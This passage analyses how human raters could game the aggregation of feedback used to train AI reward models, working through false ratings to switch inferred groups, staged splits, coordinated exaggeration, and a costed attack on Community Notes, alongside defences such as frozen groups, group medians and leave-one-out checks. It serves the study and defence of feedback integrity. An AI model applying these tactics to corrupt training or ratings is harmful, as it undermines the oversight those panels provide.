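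Some raters might misreport their preferences without thinking of it as cheating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that people who rate an AI's outputs have a reason to misreport because they care about how the trained AI will behave. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) raises the same concern about systems that combine reward models from different users, and one of its own methods learns a separate reward model for each cluster of users. Researchers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous have an unusually strong motive to misreport. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommendation system in which users distort their ratings to benefit others, and finds that nobody ends up worse off. That result doesn't carry over to a research panel. Each user of a recommendation system gets their own results,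 but a panel produces one reward for everybody, so the ambitious school loses when a pragmatist's false ratings put P ahead.

Changing the clustering method may not solve the problem. *The impossibility of strategy-proof clustering* (Perote-Pena and Perote, 2003) considers people whose reports determine both which cluster they join and a decision made within that cluster. Each person has one ideal outcome and likes others less the further they are from it. The paper proves that, under these conditions, no clustering method makes honesty everyone's best policy in every case. The theorem does not strictly cover the equal-school rule, which combines all the groups into a single reward. But the example of the pragmatist who gives seven false ratings shows that the equal-school rule is not strategyproof when the operator groups raters by their past scores.

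## How can a whole school gain from how groups are drawn?

The pragmatist who gave seven false ratings acted alone and had to pose as a member of the ambitious school. When a whole school cooperates, nobody has to pose as a member of another. Its members can get the algorithm to count them as two schools, exaggerate their scores together, or submit more ratings than everyone else.

### Splitting one school into two

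In an earlier example, accidentally splitting the eight pragmatists into groups of five and three made P win under the equal-school rule. Two groups of four would also change the result, from Q winning by 0.625 to 0.575 to P winning by 0.70 to 0.583. The sizes don't matter because the pragmatists supply two of the three group averages either way.

The pragmatists can split into two groups by disagreeing about something they don't care about. Suppose the twelve earlier proposals, which divided the two schools cleanly, are followed by a thirteenth about file formats for experiment logs. Everyone on the panel would mildly approve of it, but four of the eight pragmatists agree to vote against it. The panel now has three distinct voting records, each shared by four people. Polis would choose three groups because their silhouette score is 1, the maximum. Two groups score lower because the eight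 pragmatists no longer vote identically. The four pragmatists have changed the outcome for P and Q by casting one false vote each.

Real colleagues disagree more than this, which makes a split harder to fake. Suppose each rater also votes against everybody else on two further proposals, so that any two colleagues differ on four. The same four pragmatists would then each have to vote against seven unimportant proposals for three groups to score better than two on the full voting records. That comes to 28 false votes, four times as many as the lone pragmatist needed. But the four pragmatists' false votes fall on proposals whose rewards the school doesn't mind distorting, while the lone pragmatist's fell on proposals that divided the schools and could lose the pragmatists earlier wins. All eight can also score everything else honestly.

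Once one school has split, the other has a reason to follow.

| Pragmatist groups | Ambitious groups | Pragmatists' share of the weight | P | Q | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.800 | 0.550 | P |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |

If the schools keep splitting, the larger one eventually gets more groups, and so more weight, because it has more members to divide. In the last row every rater is a group of one, so the equal-school rule gives the same result as the pooled mean.

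The first split gives the pragmatists two thirds of the weight, which matches their share of the panel, so they could defend it as fair. But that argument supports the pooled mean, and an operator who chose the equal-school rule did so to stop headcount from deciding the weights. It also doesn't justify further splits, since four groups against one would give the pragmatists 80% of the weight with 67% of the members.

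Splitting a group affects some bridging rules more than others. If the reward is the lowest group average, a split that leaves scores unchanged has no effect, and Q still wins by 0.50 to 0.20. If the reward is instead the product of the group averages, much as Polis multiplies agreement rates, Q wins by 0.375 to 0.190 with two groups. Each extra pragmatist group multiplies Q's reward by another 0.50 but P's by 0.95. Q therefore leads by only 0.188 to 0.181 if the pragmatists split into two groups, and P wins by 0.171 to 0.094 if they split into three.

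Declared schools can also split without anyone voting falsely, because four pragmatists can simply announce a new school. They would have to do so openly, though, and colleagues would ask how they differ from the four they left, whereas nobody has to explain a split produced by an algorithm. Whoever decides which schools count could also refuse to recognise the new one.

### The clone problem

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem with candidates. They call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, and they want voting rules under which adding a clone doesn't help or hurt anyone else. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced this condition, independence of clones, in 1987.

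Many rules fail it, including the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. If the twelve researchers rank only P and Q, P wins by eight points to four. If two copies of Q are then added, and everybody ranks them just below the original, P gets three points from each pragmatist, for a total of 24. Q gets two from each pragmatist and three from each ambitious researcher, for a total of 28. Q now wins, although two thirds of the panel still prefer P.

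AI training has this problem because developers often fit reward models to raters' judgments of which of two answers is better. The standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average, much as a Borda count does. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of an answer can substantially change the rewards this method produces. Their alternative weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then takes most of its weight from the original and little from unrelated answers.

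Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a small OpenAI model, which also simulated three kinds of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest reward, but art overtook it when near-copies were added to the data. With the new weights, adding them hardly changed the rewards. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

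The proof assumes that there is a known measure of distance between answers and that each rater's opinion changes only gradually with that distance. It also assumes that the comparisons include every pair of answers and reflect the preferences of the whole population of raters. The assumption about gradual change is doubtful for research proposals, because two proposals can share almost all their text and differ in one control condition that decides whether the experiment is worth running.

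More importantly, the clones in this work are answers, whereas a school that splits makes extra copies of a group of raters. Procaccia and colleagues' algorithm receives no information about who made which comparison. Applying its weights to raters instead could let a rater take most of a colleague's influence by scoring almost, but not exactly, as the colleague does. In one of their examples, adding a near-copy of an answer cuts the original's weight from 0.375 to 0.025, and the copy gets 0.395.

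Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, offer a method that avoids this and works for anything with a measure of distance. They had social media posts in mind, but an operator could apply it to raters as follows:

1. Choose a distance r and link any two raters whose records differ on no more than r proposals.
2. Put raters with exactly the same links in one class. Give every class the same weight, and divide it equally among the members.
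3. Repeat this for every r from zero up to a chosen limit, and average the results.

The second step is the equal-school rule with classes in place of schools. Averaging reduces the effect of a split, because two halves of a school that differ only slightly count as separate classes for only a small part of the range. In the version of the example where colleagues' records are otherwise identical, the limit can be set at twelve, the number of proposals on which the schools differ. One staged disagreement then raises the pragmatists' weight from 50% to 51.4%, which still leaves Q the winner, and they would need four staged disagreements for P to win.

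A school can still gain by staging enough disagreements, and someone has to choose the limit and the measure of distance. Berriaud and colleagues say that people should agree on the measure openly. An earlier paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025), suggests similar weights for the questions in apps that advise people how to vote. An operator could also weight a panel's past proposals this way, so that several near-identical proposals about log formats counted for little more than one.

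The method also discounts people who sincerely agree. In a small simulation, Berriaud and colleagues added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26, which included six similar posts from independent users. Without the weights, the variants and their original took up nearly half the feed. The weights cut their share to about that of a few independent posts, but also reduced the share of the six sincere posts. The eight pragmatists would be discounted in the same way. If they reached their view of P separately, their agreement is evidence that P is good, and the weights discard some of that evidence. The discount is easier to justify if they all learned the view from the same supervisor, but their scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

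### Exaggerating together

A school can also gain without changing the groups, by giving extreme scores. If all eight pragmatists give P a 1 and Q a 0, P wins under the equal-school rule by 0.60 to 0.375. If the ambitious researchers respond by giving P a 0 and Q a 1, the proposals tie at 0.50. The scores then show which proposal each school prefers, but not how good anyone thinks either proposal is.

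Exaggeration can also change which groups an algorithm finds. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) considers online consultations that summarise many opinions by displaying a few representative ones. In its example, 27 people state their ideal room temperature. Nine want between 11°C and 19°C, nine between 21°C and 29°C, and nine between 31°C and 39°C. The system displays the three temperatures that minimise the total squared distance from each person's ideal to the nearest of the three, which is the k-means objective. Here they are 15°C, 25°C and 35°C.

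Now suppose the person who wants 32°C asks for 55°C. The best three temperatures become 17.86°C, 32.75°C and 55°C. This one false report creates a group of one, pushes the other 26 people into two groups, and moves the apparent middle temperature close to the 32°C the person wants. A request for 54°C would have achieved much less, giving 15°C, 25.6°C and 38.25°C.

Other ways of summarising the same reports don't reward the false report in this way. When choosing a single number, the median is strategyproof, provided everybody prefers results closer to their own ideal, because it depends only on the order of the reports. Minimising plain distances instead of squared ones gives 15°C, 25°C and 36°C after the false report, which doesn't clearly help the person who made it. The median's guarantee can fail when people choose several things at once. It also wouldn't protect an operator who averaged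 the two schools' medians, since a school whose members exaggerate together moves its own median.

Behrens and colleagues also suggest that participants may drift towards the false middle they see, which could make proposals more and more extreme. They call this a hypothesis and support it with worked examples, but they have no data on how real participants behave.

Scores on a rating panel have a maximum and a minimum, so nobody can submit the equivalent of 55°C on a single proposal, but a rater could still build up an unusual record over many proposals. The gain could be larger than in a consultation, because Behrens and colleagues' display only places the group of one beside groups of 14 and 12, whereas the equal-school rule would give it a third of the total weight. A school could therefore gain a second group by having one member score strangely while the other seven scored as usual.

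Declared schools can exaggerate their scores just as easily. Their members know who else belongs, which may make it easier to agree on a plan. But exaggerating can't gain them an extra group, because their labels don't depend on their scores.

Asking people which of two proposals is better, instead of asking for scores, would leave less room for exaggeration but would lose information about how strongly they feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons from just two people, no method can always recover the average of the rewards they would give.

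### Rating more, and marking down

Community Notes contributors choose how much to rate, so a small group can supply a large part of the data. Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and found that once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, even without coordinating, only unhelpful notes reached the public.

Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most settings. Sparse ratings are probably part of the reason. In a separate test with 2,000 honest raters who each rated all of 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. A panel whose members all score every proposal would have similarly dense ratings, though from far fewer people.

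Truong and colleagues used the public Community Notes code from June 2025, which X's documentation page *Open-source code* describes as reproducing the scoring that X runs in production. Defenders of Community Notes could still reply that the live system has safeguards beyond the core algorithm. The only one that Truong and colleagues describe running is the filter on raters who often disagree with the verdicts. Turning it off made little difference, and when the bad raters targeted one side's notes, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

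They don't discuss the rule that a note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of zero. That rule would hardly have helped, because it can only keep notes hidden, which is what these raters want. X's entry requirements are a better reply to the simulation. X admits only accounts that are at least six months old and have a verified phone number, while the simulation starts with the bad raters already admitted. Recruiting 12% of the real contributors would be very hard.

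Fewer real contributors may be needed, because a small share of them give most of the ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that roughly 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth also rated in a more politically one-sided way than less active people. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes on public display, or about 3%, lost that status.

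This overstates the effect on the live site, because Nudo and colleagues lifted X's two-week lock on note status for the test. They also removed only the most active raters, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from losing these people's views and how much from losing so many ratings. The result shows how much influence a person can gain by rating more than everyone else, though it isn't evidence that the ten were trying to manipulate anything. A school with time to spare could do the same deliberately.

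The equal-school rule gives some protection on a panel. If all eight pragmatists score P and Q but only two of the ambitious researchers find the time, the pooled mean for P rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The equal-school rule still gives 0.575 for P and 0.625 for Q, because each group's average stays the same. But the operator has to apply the same weights when training the reward model. Otherwise a rater who scores 300 proposals will shape its predictions ten times as much as one who scores 30. In the study by Baig and colleagues, two raters supplied most of the answer key without any apparent wish to dominate it. Declared schools have this problem too, but only an inferred grouping lets busy raters also affect how raters are grouped, because their ratings do most to determine which divisions the algorithm finds.

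Marking down is a more serious threat on a panel that uses a bridging rule. If the reward is the lower of the two group averages, the pragmatists can't raise P's reward above 0.20, because that is the ambitious researchers' average for P. But they can lower Q's reward. If five of the eight pragmatists give Q a 0, their group's average for Q falls from 0.50 to 0.19, and P wins. This works equally well whether the operator infers the two groups or asks everyone to declare a school.

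## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An operator can make most kinds of manipulation harder, but the defences usually disadvantage honest raters too. Community Notes has the most developed defences, and Selvam and colleagues estimated what an attacker would have to pay to get past them. Some of these defences are much less effective on a panel of twelve, and at least one can help the manipulator.

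### The price of moving one note

Selvam and colleagues calculate the cost C of lifting a single note over the threshold as:

C = c_m + n_v·n_a·c_a + n_v·c_v

| Part of the cost | Estimate | How X could raise it | What honest contributors would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_m: training a model to predict who will like a note | About $0 | Publish less code and data | The ability to check the system |
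| c_a: keeping one account | $3 a month | Stricter identity checks | Access, for some of them |
| c_v: casting one rating | $0.05 | Tests that block automated rating | Time |
| n_v: ratings needed | About 10 | A higher threshold, or more ratings per note | Speed, because good notes appear later |
| n_a: accounts needed per rating | 1 | Check scores against a random sample of raters | Little, if everyone can still rate |

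Each account costs $3, the price of a prepaid phone plan, because X requires a verified phone number. Each rating costs five cents, which is ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten accounts and ten ratings cost $30.50.

This figure excludes the 100 ratings that each simulated account first gave to establish its position. At five cents a rating, they add $50 for ten accounts, so a first attack would cost about $80 unless software cast the ratings. The attacker could then reuse the accounts. A government or a political campaign could easily afford either sum, although X's other safeguards would raise the cost.

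These prices don't apply to a panel. An attacker can't add a thirteenth seat by buying a phone plan, and a pragmatist already on the panel has to score the earlier proposals anyway, so seven false ratings take no extra time. An expert who rates falsely does risk their reputation, which the cost model leaves out because Community Notes contributors appear under automatically generated aliases.

### Choosing who rates what

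The attack depends on contributors being able to rate any note. If X counted only the ratings of a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every rating that counted, which would raise the cost of accounts from $30 to $3,000.

X adopted a milder version that discards fewer ratings. Everyone can still rate freely, but X also asks some contributors for ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It then recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues call this population sample filtering and justify it with the cost model rather than with results from the live site. Requested ratings should also reduce the influence of the most active contributors, whom Nudo and colleagues found to be selective about what they rate.

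On a research panel, the operator can assign every proposal to every rater. Nobody can then change groups by skipping proposals or gain influence by rating more proposals than their colleagues. But the pragmatist who wants to join the ambitious group can still score seven of the twelve earlier proposals falsely.

Drawing raters at random doesn't solve this. Suppose the pragmatist has already changed groups, and the operator draws two raters from each group to score both P and Q. The draw includes the relocated pragmatist 40% of the time, and P then wins by 0.763 to 0.563. Otherwise Q wins by 0.625 to 0.575. P's average lead is 0.05, the same as when all twelve raters take part. The manipulation is therefore less reliable in any one contest, but over many contests it pushes the AI toward P just as strongly. Random sampling works on X because an attacker's accounts are a tiny share of all contributors,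 but it can't dilute the influence of one rater in twelve.

Assigned raters may also lack expertise in the proposals they judge. Baig and colleagues found that their raters sometimes judged proposals outside their specialism, and they recommend organising future panels around narrower areas of expertise. That would probably improve the scores, but it would also send Q, the plan to explain a small model completely, mostly to the ambitious school, since the people who know most about such work tend to believe in it. An operator could draw raters at random from everyone who knows the topic, but would still have to make sure that both schools were among them.

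### Looking for raters who move together

X searches for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. It can drop their ratings, or rerun the algorithm without them and see which notes' scores change sharply. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best matched to their attack, because accounts that repeatedly rate the same target notes become easier to spot. A group that attacks one note and then disbands leaves much less evidence.

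The method depends on people choosing what to rate. If an operator assigns every proposal to everyone, all twelve raters appear together every time, leaving only the similarity of their scores to examine. An honest school would show that similarity too. Even when raters choose, a lone manipulator has no accomplices to be correlated with.

Another of X's safeguards adapts better. X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then falls short has to gather more ratings. On a panel of twelve, the operator could leave out each rater in turn and see whether the winner changes. With the original groups, Q wins all twelve recalculations. After the pragmatist has moved, P wins eleven and loses only when the pragmatist is left out, which would show the operator that P's victory depends on one person.

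Two pragmatists can defeat this check by both joining the ambitious group, because P still wins when either one is left out. The check can also flag an honest researcher whose views happen to be decisive, so a flag justifies pausing a reward but not punishing anyone.

### Requiring approval from both sides

X requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of zero. This stops a crowd of supporters from one side, but it barely hinders the two-phase attack, because the accounts have already taken positions on both sides before they rate the target. Ten accounts spread evenly along the line include five on each side, one more than the rule requires. An attacker whose accounts were all on one side would need only four more, for about $12.

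A similar rule on the panel could fail in the same way. Suppose the operator rewards a proposal only if at least one member of each group scores it above 0.50. P fails at first, because all four ambitious researchers give it 0.20. If one pragmatist joins their group, that person's 0.95 counts as the ambitious school's approval, and P passes. Requiring a majority of each group is much safer, because five of the eight pragmatists would have to switch to outnumber the four ambitious researchers. But Q fails under both versions, because no pragmatist scores it above 0.50. With the original groups, neither proposal earns a reward, so the AI learns nothing from the comparison.

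The drawback on X is that published notes can later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 published notes and found that 30.2% did. Notes about health or politics and notes on posts by influential accounts were especially likely to disappear. Some of the opposing raters who pulled notes down may have been correcting mistakes, but a rule that needs their approval also lets them remove a note they merely dislike.

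Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on content policy, warns that such rules account only for the divisions the algorithm measures. If the algorithm models disagreement along a single dimension, a note that harms a minority may pass because the larger groups agree on it. A research proposal could likewise win approval from both interpretability schools while relying on an assumption that AI control researchers reject.

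### Freezing the groups

An operator could calculate groups from one closed round of scores and then keep them fixed for, say, six months. Raters could not then change groups in response to a particular proposal, as the three Alliance members did in Belfast once they knew how many votes Trimble needed. Nor could the algorithm move a rater to another group during that time just because a colleague had left.

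However, a freeze helps anyone who changed groups before it began. Without a freeze, the pragmatist who gave seven false ratings has to keep scoring falsely about half the time to stay in the ambitious group. During the six-month freeze, the same person can score everything honestly and shift every contest like P and Q by 0.10. The operator could make this harder by announcing only afterwards which rounds determined the groups, though raters might reasonably object.

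Freezing group assignments also disadvantages honest raters. A mistaken placement lasts as long as the freeze unless the operator allows appeals, a newcomer has no group until the next calculation, and someone who changes their mind keeps the old label. The operator also must not be able to lift the freeze whenever it becomes inconvenient, as the Northern Ireland Assembly did with its 30-day wait.

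### How much should an operator publish?

Raters can check their own groups only if they know how the algorithm works and what data it used. But people who rate AI outputs become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey. Community Notes' public files, for example, make an attack easier to plan, but they also allowed Selvam and colleagues to find the weakness and develop a filter against it. They do not recommend making the prediction model harder to build, because X would have to become less open.

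X also forbids outsiders from training models on the text of notes, which is one step of the attack. This ban probably deters academic researchers more than anonymous attackers.

Keeping the method secret would do little to prevent gaming, because expert raters can guess roughly how the operator groups them and which school a proposal will please. They would find it harder to guess which of their scores the operator uses to form the groups. Suppose the operator uses six of the twelve earlier proposals, chosen at random, and doesn't reveal which. Seven false ratings would then move the pragmatist to another group only half the time, and guaranteeing the move would take ten. The operator could give the list of six to an outsider before scoring starts and publish it after the round closes, so that raters could check the calculation. The drawback is that using six proposals would group honest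 raters less reliably than using all twelve.

X's 48-hour delay in releasing data didn't stop the simulated attack. On a panel, a delay until the end of the round is more useful, because nobody can adjust scores in that round after seeing where they stand. They can still use that information when they score the next round.

A third option is to show the data only to auditors, but its value depends on how much they can see. When Meta asked its Oversight Board how to extend Community Notes beyond the United States, it gave the Board confidential headline figures, including the number of contributors and the average time to consensus. The Board said it could not use these to analyse the programme's successes or failures, and called for researchers to have access to the data. Meta says it plans to publish data comparable to X's. An auditor of a research panel would need every score, the code,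 and permission to rerun the grouping with different settings. Even then, raters would have to trust the auditor's conclusions because they could not check the data themselves.

When the raters are twelve known experts, keeping the rule secret protects too little to justify the lost accountability. The operator could publish the grouping method and the aggregation rule, tell each rater, once the round closes, their own group and the scores that determined it, and show the full table only to an auditor. Raters would still learn which scores to falsify next time, so the operator also needs a rule that limits how much one person can gain by falsifying them.

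### Can a rule make honesty the best policy?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, looks for such a rule for training an AI on several people's comparisons of its outputs. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get an AI they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. A weaker standard lets each rater gain at most a small amount, ε, by misreporting.

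They show that two existing methods fail the stricter test. In one example, answer A has half a point of each of two qualities, while answer B has three quarters of a point of the first quality and none of the second. One rater values only the first quality and the other values only the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, A's total falls to 0.50 and B, the answer that rater prefers, wins.

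Ruling out all such gains can greatly reduce the benefit to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters may deliver as little as 1/k of the greatest possible average benefit to them, or about 8% for twelve raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two answers. Following one rater works badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two fixed answers works badly if both are nearly worthless.

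This is a worst case, and some real choices are easier. When P and Q are the only options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because nobody gains by voting for the proposal they like less. P would win by eight votes to four, but whoever recruited the panel would have decided the result, as with the pooled mean.

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

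1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature of an answer. The estimate is the set of weights that makes the comparisons most likely, known as the maximum likelihood estimate or MLE.
2. Work out the range of other weights that would also fit the comparisons reasonably well.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across all raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
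4. Choose the AI behaviour that does best when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

Exaggerating a preference doesn't move the median, so any remaining gain from lying comes mostly from errors in the estimates. The upper limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. The limit is also lower if the comparisons cover the full range of things the AI might learn to do.

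The second guarantee concerns how far the resulting AI falls short of the best one for the raters as a whole. Part of that shortfall shrinks only with more raters. Going from 12 raters to 48 would roughly halve this part, but collecting more scores from the same 12 wouldn't reduce it.

Both guarantees assume that a rater's opinion is a weighted sum of known features, and that the AI can change any feature without affecting the others. Research proposals seldom fit these assumptions. A good control condition, for example, may be valuable only with the right measurement.

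### Strategyproof rules and inferred groups

The median can also ignore a minority. If the eight pragmatists all give features the same weights, the median for every feature is theirs, and the ambitious school has no influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't sort raters into groups, and their guarantee covers one rater misreporting on a fixed set of comparisons. If an operator added groups to protect the minority and inferred them from the same ratings, raters would have a second way to gain by lying, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

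*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies several kinds of rule, including random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. Lying can't help, because what someone reports matters only if the rule picks them. To give the schools equal influence, an operator could pick a group at random and then a member of that group. P would win half the time. Once one pragmatist has used seven false ratings to join the ambitious group, P wins 60% of the time. This version is strategyproof only as long as the ratings don't determine the groups.

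Medians are still useful within groups, even without a guarantee. If the equal-school rule averages the two groups' medians instead of their means, one pragmatist joining the four ambitious researchers leaves that group's median for P at 0.20, and Q wins by 0.625 to 0.575 as before. The table gives the number of pragmatists who must cooperate for P to win.

| What the pragmatists do | Using group means | Using group medians |
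|---|---|---|
| Join the ambitious group and score P and Q honestly | 1 | 4 |
| Stay in their own group and exaggerate | 2 | 4 |
| Split their group by staging a disagreement | 4 | 4 |

This change would also protect the reward from an algorithm that misplaces one rater by accident. It would not protect against splitting, and it would not help schools with only one or two scores, because the median of one or two scores is the same as their mean. It would also stop a strong opinion held by only a few members of a school from affecting the school's score.

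Some researchers try to reward raters directly for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies how to adjust raters' weights over many rounds so that honest raters gain influence or money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that encourage honest answers even when nobody can immediately check them. One of these, output agreement, pays people for matching someone else's answer, which would favour the larger school on a divided panel. Payment also depends on raters caring more about the money than about the result. That is plausible for crowd workers, but a researcher who thinks a proposal bears on the safety of advanced AI may be willing to forgo a bonus.

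### Persuasion or pretence?

An operator worried about strategic rating might flag anyone who moves from one group to the other. This would also flag people who had honestly changed their minds, as good discussion among experts should sometimes lead them to do.

The raters in TASTE had good reasons to reconsider. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a further 9% arose because one rater didn't know about relevant earlier work. Baig and colleagues describe a rater who defended a simple proposal as a sensible first step, while her partner objected that it wasn't novel. She then gave her partner's favourite the same score as her own, but still ranked hers slightly higher.

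Discussion seems to have done more than lead partners to average their scores. Agreement with other raters was 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, compared with 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores. Both figures rest on only about 50 comparisons.

A detector of group changes would probably punish persuasion, though this is an inference, because TASTE recorded changes in scores and didn't sort its raters into schools. Suppose the ambitious school's arguments persuade a pragmatist, who then sides with that school on seven of the next twelve proposals, just as the rater with seven false ratings did. If the operator reduced the pragmatist's weight, colleagues would learn not to concede a point.

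It would be fairer to judge the move by its effect on the reward. A pragmatist who has fully converted to the ambitious school scores P and Q as that school does. Under the equal-school rule, the rewards stay at 0.575 and 0.625, and leaving out any one rater makes no difference. A pragmatist who only pretends to have converted still scores P and Q as a pragmatist, which puts P ahead, and leaving that person out reverses the result. The leave-one-out check therefore flags the pretender but not the convert.

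It would also flag a researcher who sincerely shares most of the ambitious school's views but thinks P is excellent. The operator needs more evidence to tell this person from a pretender. Written reasons help if raters give them with each score, especially if a colleague remembers making the argument that changed the rater's mind. Reasons alone aren't enough, because an expert or an AI system can write a plausible justification for almost any score.

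Consistency on unseen proposals would be harder to fake. The operator could add new proposals to the round without saying which scores will affect training. Someone who has been persuaded should apply the new view to all of them, including the ones that matter most to their old school. A pretender would want to return to the old view when a score affects training, but can't tell which scores do. On a small panel, the operator might need dozens of scores to distinguish either pattern from ordinary inconsistency. In the meantime, it could leave P and Q out of training or ask researchers from outside the panel to score them, without reducing anyone's weight.

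## Who should decide which groups count as schools?

Freezing groups or using their medians protects schools from manipulation, but only after somebody has decided which groups are schools. An algorithm can identify groups of raters who score alike. Under the equal-school rule, recognising such a group as a school gives it a share of the reward, and the ratings can't show whether it deserves one.

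People can easily confuse finding a group with recognising it. The Computational Democracy Project uses "opinion group" both for the clusters that Polis finds and for hypothetical "real world" types of opinion that might lie behind people's votes. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association near Amsterdam that tried Polis once. Polis reported consensus, but the association's leader could see no connection in substance between the statements, and the association stopped using the software. Connor explains that Polis ignores what the statements mean. This is one user's complaint, and Connor found no similar public complaint, but alignment researchers could react the same way to a "school" whose members share no idea that any of them can name.

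Recognising a group also means giving up anonymity, a common democratic standard that requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. In the twelve-rater example, suppose a pragmatist and an ambitious researcher swap their scores for P and Q but stay in their groups. The panel has submitted the same twelve pairs of scores, but P now wins by 0.622 to 0.609. Anonymity is a standard in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgements into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) urges AI developers to learn from this field, but accepts that they may have grounds for unequal weights, such as some evaluators having more experience. An operator should be able to give such grounds for every group it recognises.

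### Five tests for a school

An operator could use several tests to decide whether a proposed group is a school, but each would wrongly admit some groups or wrongly exclude some.

| Test | Group it could wrongly admit | Group it could wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Size: it has at least three members | Three pragmatists whom the algorithm separated from the other five by accident | The only two AI control researchers on the panel |
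| Stability: it reappears when the algorithm uses other past proposals | Raters who are merely stricter than their colleagues | A school that disagrees with the others about only a few kinds of proposal |
| Reasons: its members judge on different grounds | Half of a school that always agrees with the other half but explains its scores differently | Researchers who judge well but explain themselves badly |
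| Competence: its members' past judgements proved right | Researchers who are good at checkable work and share a blind spot elsewhere | The ambitious school, whose methods still fail its own strictest tests |
| Acceptance: its members agree that they are a school | Four pragmatists who staged a disagreement to gain weight | Researchers with a shared outlook who each believe they judge purely on merit |

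A group's size on a panel is a poor guide to whether it counts as a school, because size depends on whom the operator recruited. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, makes the same criticism of training on human preferences. It argues that an AI "aligned to aggregate preference" really follows "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample". A laboratory that hires only two control researchers can hardly cite their small number as a reason not to recognise them as a school.

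Testing for stability helps rule out chance, but it needs a long record. Suppose two control researchers differ from everyone else on only two of the twelve earlier proposals. If the operator reruns the algorithm on random samples of six proposals, 23% of the samples will include neither of those two proposals, and the algorithm won't find the group. Strict raters may stay together in every sample. Subtracting each rater's average score removes simple strictness, much as Community Notes adjusts for leniency, but it doesn't remove every scoring habit.

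An operator who wants to know whether raters differ in their reasons has to ask for them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge AI answers to 107 prompts. Three participants saw each prompt, marked each of three answers acceptable or not, and briefly explained why. In one illustration, both 1957 and 1963 are acceptable dates for the country's independence, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. A reward that kept only the most popular answer would lose the other date and the reading of history behind it.

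Chua and colleagues emphasise that at least two answers had majority support on 79% of the prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given the same result on about 80% of the prompts. The written explanations are better evidence, since they can show that people accepted different answers for coherent reasons.

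Competence matters, but the operator can judge it more easily in individuals, when recruiting them, than in whole schools. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that training on human feedback is compatible with both democracy and epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, so the training method doesn't determine which of these a panel should follow. If the operator recognises only schools with past success, it will also favour those whose work produces quick results.

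Shared reasons come closest to defining a school, because its members share views on which research is worth doing. Whether members accept the label also matters, because people who deny that they form a school are unlikely to choose a spokesperson or answer for its scores. Neither test is enough alone, since people can invent reasons or accept a label because it gives them weight.

### What a name can change

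Even a correct label may change the people it describes. In the lecture *Kinds of People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking calls such people "moving targets" because studying and classifying them changes how they behave, which in turn alters the classification. He calls this the looping effect.

The main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. At first, patients had the symptoms people expected, typically two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become part of the standard diagnosis. Therapists then encouraged patients to reveal more.

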